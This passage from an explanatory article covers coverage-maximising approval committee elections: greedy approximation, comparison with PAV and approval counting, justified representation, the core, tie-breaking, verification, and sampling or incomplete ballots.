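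Greedy also has a theoretical weakness in very large elections. Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that finding the greedy committee is P-hard, so using many processors probably can't shorten the count dramatically in the worst case. Their reduction uses the process of repeatedly deleting the vertex with the most neighbours from a graph. If each edge is a voter who approves its two ends, greedy elects the vertices in the order of deletion. The problem stays hard without ties, because making many copies of the original ballots and adding a few single-name ones removes them all. In practice, this matters only when there are many seats, because processors can share the work within each round and ten seats need only ten successive rounds. They also prove that even the exact rule can run efficiently in parallel if the candidates can be put in a line so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch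 of it.

### How far apart the results are in experiments

Faliszewski and colleagues also used their simulated elections to compare greedy committees with the smallest committees that represent everyone, at approval probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. At every probability, greedy committees were on average at most 8 per cent larger with 20 voters and at most 11 per cent larger with 100. The greedy guarantee for 100 voters allows committees several times the smallest size. Still, when the smallest committee has four members, an average excess of 10 per cent could mean that greedy needs a fifth member in four elections out of ten.

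The greedy method also does well on random ballots. In the random election that slows down integer-programming solvers, with 1,000 voters, 50 candidates and five seats, the first winner has about 536 supporters, the most of any candidate by chance. Each later winner also happens to have above-average support among the voters still uncovered, so the number uncovered falls from 464 to about 208, 88, 34 and finally 10. The best committee leaves about eight uncovered, so the greedy committee covers roughly two fewer voters than the maximum.

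The winners can still be different people. In such an election, on average about 16 of the two million possible committees leave ten or fewer voters uncovered, and greedy finds only one of them. These committees all cover nearly the same number of voters.

The greedy method loses many voters only when a candidate draws support from several camps that each have a stronger candidate of their own, as A does in the ten-voter election and R does in the 401-voter one. Random ballots rarely produce this pattern, but real electorates with a popular compromise candidate may well have it, so the random experiments are weak evidence about them. Where an exact method is feasible, the organisers can run both methods on the actual ballots and see how many voters the greedy committee would leave out.

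## Whether an election should maximise coverage

Exhaustive search, solvers and the greedy method are all used to seek the greatest coverage. Whether an election should maximise coverage depends on what the committee is for, and that question can't be answered by an algorithm.

Suppose 100 voters fill three seats from six candidates. Sixty voters approve A1, A2 and A3, 25 approve only B, 10 approve only C, and 5 approve only D. Two other rules elect different committees from the one that maximises coverage. Counting approvals elects the k candidates with the most approvals. Proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thiele also proposed in 1895, elects the committee with the most points. A committee gets one point for the first member a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on.

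| Committee | Voters covered | Total approvals | PAV points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A's | 60 | 180 | 110 |
| Two A's and B | 85 | 145 | 115 |
| One A, B and C | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Electing one A with B and C covers the most voters, leaving out only D's five supporters. PAV elects two A's and B. Counting approvals elects all three A's, which leaves 40 voters with nobody they approve of.

Exhaustive search finds the winners under any of these rules, here by scoring 20 committees. For PAV, the program keeps one row of bits for the voters with at least one approved member, another for those with at least two, and so on, which multiplies the work by roughly k. Counting approvals needs no search, but Sornat and colleagues note that finding the winners is NP-hard under all of Thiele's other rules. These include both PAV and coverage, so computational difficulty is no reason to prefer PAV.

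The three rules differ only in how many points they give for a voter's second and third representatives. If a second representative is worth a points, a second A adds 60a points to the committee, while C adds 10, so one A with B and C wins only if a is below 1/6. If a third representative is worth b points, the three A's win only if b is above 25/60, or 5/12. PAV sets a to 1/2 and b to 1/3, so it elects two A's and B. Coverage sets both to zero.

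### What one representative is worth

The argument for maximising coverage is that a voter's first representative matters most. One acceptable committee member can raise her concerns, and a second with the same views may only repeat them. Lackner and Skowron recommend maximising coverage for deliberative groups, where the organisers want to include as many different opinions as possible without giving popular ones extra weight.

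Lindeboom and colleagues give several reasons for using coverage to summarise online debates. More participants find their own view in the summary, which they may value in itself and which may make them trust the platform and come back. Readers get a broader picture of the group's opinions. Lindeboom and colleagues also cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that a group with varied ways of thinking reaches better decisions, which is relevant because the chosen statements often start the next round of discussion.

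The weakness appears when the committee votes. If each member has one vote, B and C can outvote A, although 35 voters elected them and 60 elected A. Chamberlin and Courant's weighted voting would correct this by giving A 60 votes, B 25 and C 10. But A could then decide every vote alone, so B's and C's votes would never affect the result.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, describe an even more lopsided election. Of 100 voters, 98 approve both a and b, one approves c and one approves d, and there are three seats. Maximising coverage requires electing c and d, which leaves one seat for the other 98 voters. Aziz and colleagues argue that a widely held position often deserves several members, both to reflect its popularity and because different people express different aspects of it.

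Coverage can also reward voters who hide their support for a popular candidate. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, five voters fill two seats. Three approve only a, one approves only c, and one approves a and b. The committee {a, c} covers everyone and wins. If the last voter leaves a off her ballot, {a, b} and {a, c} each cover four voters. If the tie-break favours {a, b}, she gets both of her candidates. PAV has the same kind of weakness, but electing the candidates with the most approvals does not.

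Coverage is a reasonable aim for a committee that mainly advises or debates, or for a set of sites or statements where each person needs only one. PAV is the better choice for a board that takes binding decisions by majority vote, because a camp's number of seats should grow with its size.

### Justified representation

Maximising coverage does protect groups that are large enough. Since n voters fill k seats, n/k voters can claim one seat as their share. A committee provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter approves a committee member. Every committee with maximum coverage provides justified representation.

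To prove this, suppose a committee has the greatest coverage, but such a group exists and its members all approve candidate c. Call a voter a sole supporter of a committee member if she approves that member and no other. Nobody is a sole supporter of two members, and nobody in the group is a sole supporter of anyone. The k members therefore have at most n − n/k sole supporters in total, so at least one member has at most

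(n − n/k)/k = n/k − n/k².

If c replaces that member, the committee loses at most n/k − n/k² voters and gains the whole group, which has at least n/k. Its coverage rises by at least n/k², which is impossible because its coverage was already the maximum.

The same calculation proves Kehne's separate result that any committee whose coverage is less than n/k² below the maximum also provides justified representation. In the 100-voter election, n/k² is about 11. The committee of two A's and B covers ten voters fewer than the maximum, so it provides justified representation. With 10,000 voters and five seats, the margin is 400 voters. An organisation that has to stop a solver early can still promise justified representation if the solver's upper bound is less than 400 voters above the coverage of the committee it has found.

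A committee is also easy to test directly. Aziz and colleagues point out that it is enough to count the uncovered supporters of each losing candidate. The committee fails if any of these counts is at least n/k, and passes otherwise.

But justified representation is a weak condition. In the 100-voter election the threshold is 33.3 voters, and B has only 25 supporters, so even a committee of the three A's satisfies it, despite leaving out 40 voters. The condition rules out some bad committees, but it is not a reason to think coverage is a better aim than the alternatives.

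### Stronger guarantees that coverage can fail

If n/k voters deserve one seat, then twice as many voters who agree on two candidates arguably deserve two. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) generalises this. For every whole number ℓ up to k, if a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, the committee must include at least ℓ members who are each approved by someone in the group. Aziz and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, extended justified representation, which requires at least one voter in the group to approve at least ℓ members. PAV always meets both conditions.

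Maximising coverage can fail both. In the election with 98 like-minded voters, two seats correspond to 66.7 voters. The 98 agree on a and b, but only one of the two is elected. Under a coverage rule, no camp can be sure of more than one seat, however large it is.

In the 100-voter election the A camp has 60 voters, fewer than the 66.7 needed to claim two seats, so electing one A breaks neither condition. If seven supporters of C and D switched to the A's, the camp would have 67 voters and could claim two seats, but maximising coverage would still elect only one A. Many electoral systems use the lower Droop quota, under which a group deserves a seat if it has more than n/(k + 1) voters. With three seats, a group of more than 25 voters deserves one seat and a group of more than 50 deserves two, so the original 60 voters already have a valid complaint. Kehne notes that committees with the greatest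 coverage still satisfy justified representation under the Droop quota.

The core is a stronger guarantee than any of these. A committee is in the core if, for every set T of candidates, fewer than |T| × n/k voters approve more candidates in T than on the committee. Those voters need not all approve the same candidates in T. Maximising coverage fails this test too, because the 98 voters each approve more candidates in {a, b} than on the committee.

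Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved in September that every election has a committee in the core, a question that had been open for about ten years. Lean has verified the theorem. Their method finds such a committee in polynomial time, using payments that also certify that the committee is in the core. Each voter has one unit of money. She gives some of it to members she approves and keeps the rest as a reserve, which must be at least as large as each of her payments. The committee is in the core if the payments can be arranged so that no member receives more than n/k and the supporters of each losing candidate together hold less than n/k in reserve.

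To see why, suppose each voter in a group approves more candidates in a set T than on the committee. Let her keep her payments to members in T, withdraw the rest, and offer her whole reserve to each unseated candidate in T whom she approves. She makes more new offers than she withdraws payments, and her reserve is at least as large as any payment she withdraws, so she now offers at least one unit in total. Committee members receive at most n/k each and unseated candidates receive less, so the candidates in T together receive less than |T| × n/k. The group therefore has fewer than |T| × n/k voters, which is too few to object.

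For the committee of two A's and B in the 100-voter election, each A voter can pay a third of a unit to each elected A and keep a third. The third A's supporters then have 20 units left, below the limit of 33.3. B's voters each pay half a unit and keep half, while C's supporters keep all 10 of their units and D's keep all 5. In the lopsided election, the 98 voters have only one member to pay, so they must keep at least half their money. Supporters of b therefore have at least 49 units left, and no arrangement of payments can work.

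Small committees don't need the new method. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that PAV always elects a committee in the core if there are at most seven seats. With eight seats, at least one of the tied winners is in the core. An organisation that prefers proportionality to coverage can therefore guarantee that its board of five is in the core by searching exhaustively for the committee with the highest PAV score.

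### Ties and spare seats

In the 100-voter election, three committees tie for the greatest coverage, each containing a different one of A1, A2 and A3. The tie is unavoidable because these three candidates have identical supporters. Lackner and Skowron show, using a one-seat election in which everyone approves the same two candidates, that no rule can treat all candidates alike and always return a single committee. Statutes therefore need a way to break ties. The simplest is to order the candidates by lot before the count, so that everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same winners.

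Alternatively, officials can draw one of the tied committees at random. Janeczko and Faliszewski study how hard it is to count the winning committees, partly because the count would help in drawing one with equal probability. When committees are small, both counting and drawing are simple, since exhaustive search can list every winning committee.

Spare seats produce another kind of tie. In the election with ten voters, B and C cover everyone, so a third seat cannot add to the coverage. A has six supporters and D has three, but either can take the seat. If a fifth candidate E stood with no supporters, B, C and E would also tie for first place, even though replacing E with A would give six voters another approved member and take none from anyone. The coverage rule satisfies what Lackner and Skowron call weak Pareto efficiency, which lets a rule elect a committee that is worse for some voters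 and better for none only if the better committee is elected in the same tie.

The statutes can solve the problem by adding a second criterion. Among the committees with the greatest coverage, the winner is the one in which the most voters have at least two approved members. If there is still a tie, the number of voters with at least three decides, and so on. Six voters have two approved members if A takes the third seat, three if D does and none if E does, so A wins it. The program keeps a separate row of bits for each number of approved members, as it does for PAV. When a candidate joins the committee, the program marks each supporter who already had one approved member in the row for two, each who already had two in the row for three, and so on. The chosen committee still has the greatest coverage, so it still provides justified representation.

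This does not help the 98 voters, because their election has no spare seat. Candidates c and d each add one voter, and the criterion for second representatives applies only after coverage is settled.

### When a seat is added

In the ten-voter election, a second seat replaces A with B and C. Larger committees can change entirely too. In the next election, nine voters choose among five candidates:

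| Candidate | Voters who approve |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| Q | 3, 5, 8 |
| R | 1, 2, 3 |
| S | 4, 5, 6 |
| T | 7, 8, 9 |

With two seats, P and Q win by covering seven voters, and no other pair covers more than six. With three seats, R, S and T win by covering all nine, and no other trio covers more than eight. Both P and Q lose their seats because the committee has grown.

Lackner and Skowron use hiring to explain why a larger committee should keep the members of the smaller one. An employer who finds money for another post wants to know whom to hire next, and advice to replace everyone already hired is useless. Counting approvals and the greedy method both keep existing members, but PAV may replace them. Lackner and Skowron add that rules which keep existing members tend to be less proportional, although nobody has proved this in general.

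The property matters little for a committee whose size is fixed in advance. But the organisation should settle the number of seats before anyone sees the ballots, because someone who chose it afterwards could remove P and Q by adding a seat. The statutes should also say how to fill a vacancy. If the remaining members keep their seats, finding the replacement who adds the most voters takes one count per candidate.

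### Whether voters can check the result

Procaccia and colleagues object that voters should not have to live under a rule whose result may be too hard to compute. This objection is serious for a parliament of several hundred seats, and it applies equally to PAV.

For small committees the objection fails, because exhaustive search is fast enough. Voters still need to be able to trust the result, and part of it can be checked without a computer. Observers can check the declared coverage by sorting the ballots into those that name at least one winner and those that name none, then counting the first pile. If a losing candidate believes that another committee has higher coverage, they can name it, and observers can check the claim in the same way.

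Confirming that no other committee covers more voters requires a full search, but anyone with the ballots can run it. Two programs written independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. For a larger committee, a solver's proof of optimality can replace the repeated search.

Someone who cannot run the whole search can still try exchanging each committee member for each losing candidate. With five seats and 100 candidates, there are 5 × 95 = 475 exchanges. If none raises the coverage, the committee provides justified representation, because the proof above used only a single exchange. Its coverage may still be below the maximum.

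Publishing the ballots so that anyone can check the result makes voting less secret. With 30 candidates there are about a billion possible ballots, so a voter could mark an unusual combination of names to prove to a vote buyer how she voted. A society that fears this can give the ballots to auditors from each side instead. In a small club with few candidates, a list of how many voters cast each ballot usually reveals little, though a unique ballot may still identify the voter.

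### Incomplete ballots and samples

All these methods assume that every voter has judged every candidate, but on Polis, participants can judge only a fraction of the statements. Lindeboom and colleagues ask how many questions are enough, where each question is put to one voter about one candidate. Complete ballots from n voters on m candidates take n × m questions.

If the organisers must choose all the questions in advance, they need at least about m² questions to come close to the greedy method's guarantee of 63.2 per cent of the greatest coverage. That saves nothing on Polis, where the number of statements grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. If later questions can depend on earlier answers, about m questions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the committee size and the desired accuracy. The organisers need at least about m questions,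 because if only one candidate has any supporters, they have to ask about nearly all the candidates to find that one.

The method for m questions imitates the greedy method. For each seat, it shows random groups of voters a list containing the members already chosen and some of the other candidates. The answers give an estimate of how many new voters each candidate would add, and the candidate with the highest estimate takes the seat. To guarantee the fraction γ of greedy's share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the full version by Lindeboom and colleagues bounds the number of questions by a constant times

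(γ/(1 − γ))² × k × m × log(km/δ).

With 1,000 statements, ten seats, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm's settings require about 835 voters to judge each statement in every round, for a total of more than eight million answers. Complete ballots would require fewer answers for any group of fewer than about 8,000 participants. Lindeboom and colleagues acknowledge that some of their algorithms would need very many questions in practice, but the algorithms did considerably better than the guarantees suggest in tests on Polis data and synthetic elections.

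If voters answer each question wrongly with some small probability, reaching the greedy algorithm's share of the maximum coverage takes about n × m questions, so nearly every voter must judge nearly every candidate. None of these results covers finding the exact winner, which can depend on a single answer.

Another way to save effort is to collect complete ballots from only a random sample of voters. Kehne analyses this for polls, participatory budgeting (where residents vote on public spending) and citizens' assemblies. The simplest method checks every possible committee and elects the one that covers the most sampled voters. For its coverage to fall short of the maximum by at most a share ε of the electorate, the sample must have about (k/ε²) × log m voters, and no method can do with substantially fewer. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the electorate.

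The logarithm appears because the sample has to be accurate for all C(m,k) committees at once. By a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that the estimate for one committee is too high by ε/2 or more is at most e^(−tε²/2) for a sample of t voters. Multiplying by the number of committees bounds the chance that any of them causes a mistake, so

t = (2/ε²) × ln(C(m,k)/δ)

voters are enough to succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For justified representation, ε can be 1/k². For three seats and 20 candidates, about 1,900 sampled ballots give justified representation for the whole electorate with a probability of 99 per cent. For five seats and 100 candidates, the number rises to about 28,400.

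With ε = 1/k², the sample grows with the fifth power of k. Kehne shows that a different method needs only about k⁴ × log m ballots and also achieves a condition stronger than extended justified representation. The method computes a PAV committee from one sample, then uses fresh samples to exchange smaller and smaller blocks of members. In some elections, any method needs at least about k³ ballots to provide justified representation.

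With the Droop quota, no fixed sample size is enough for every election. Suppose two candidates compete for one seat, and 50.001 per cent of voters support one while the rest support the other. The Droop condition requires the majority's candidate to win, but a sample of a few thousand voters picks the wrong one almost half the time. A larger sample would fail in the same way if the contest were even closer. On approval ballots from participatory budgeting elections, however, Kehne found that the methods needed fewer samples than the worst-case bounds.
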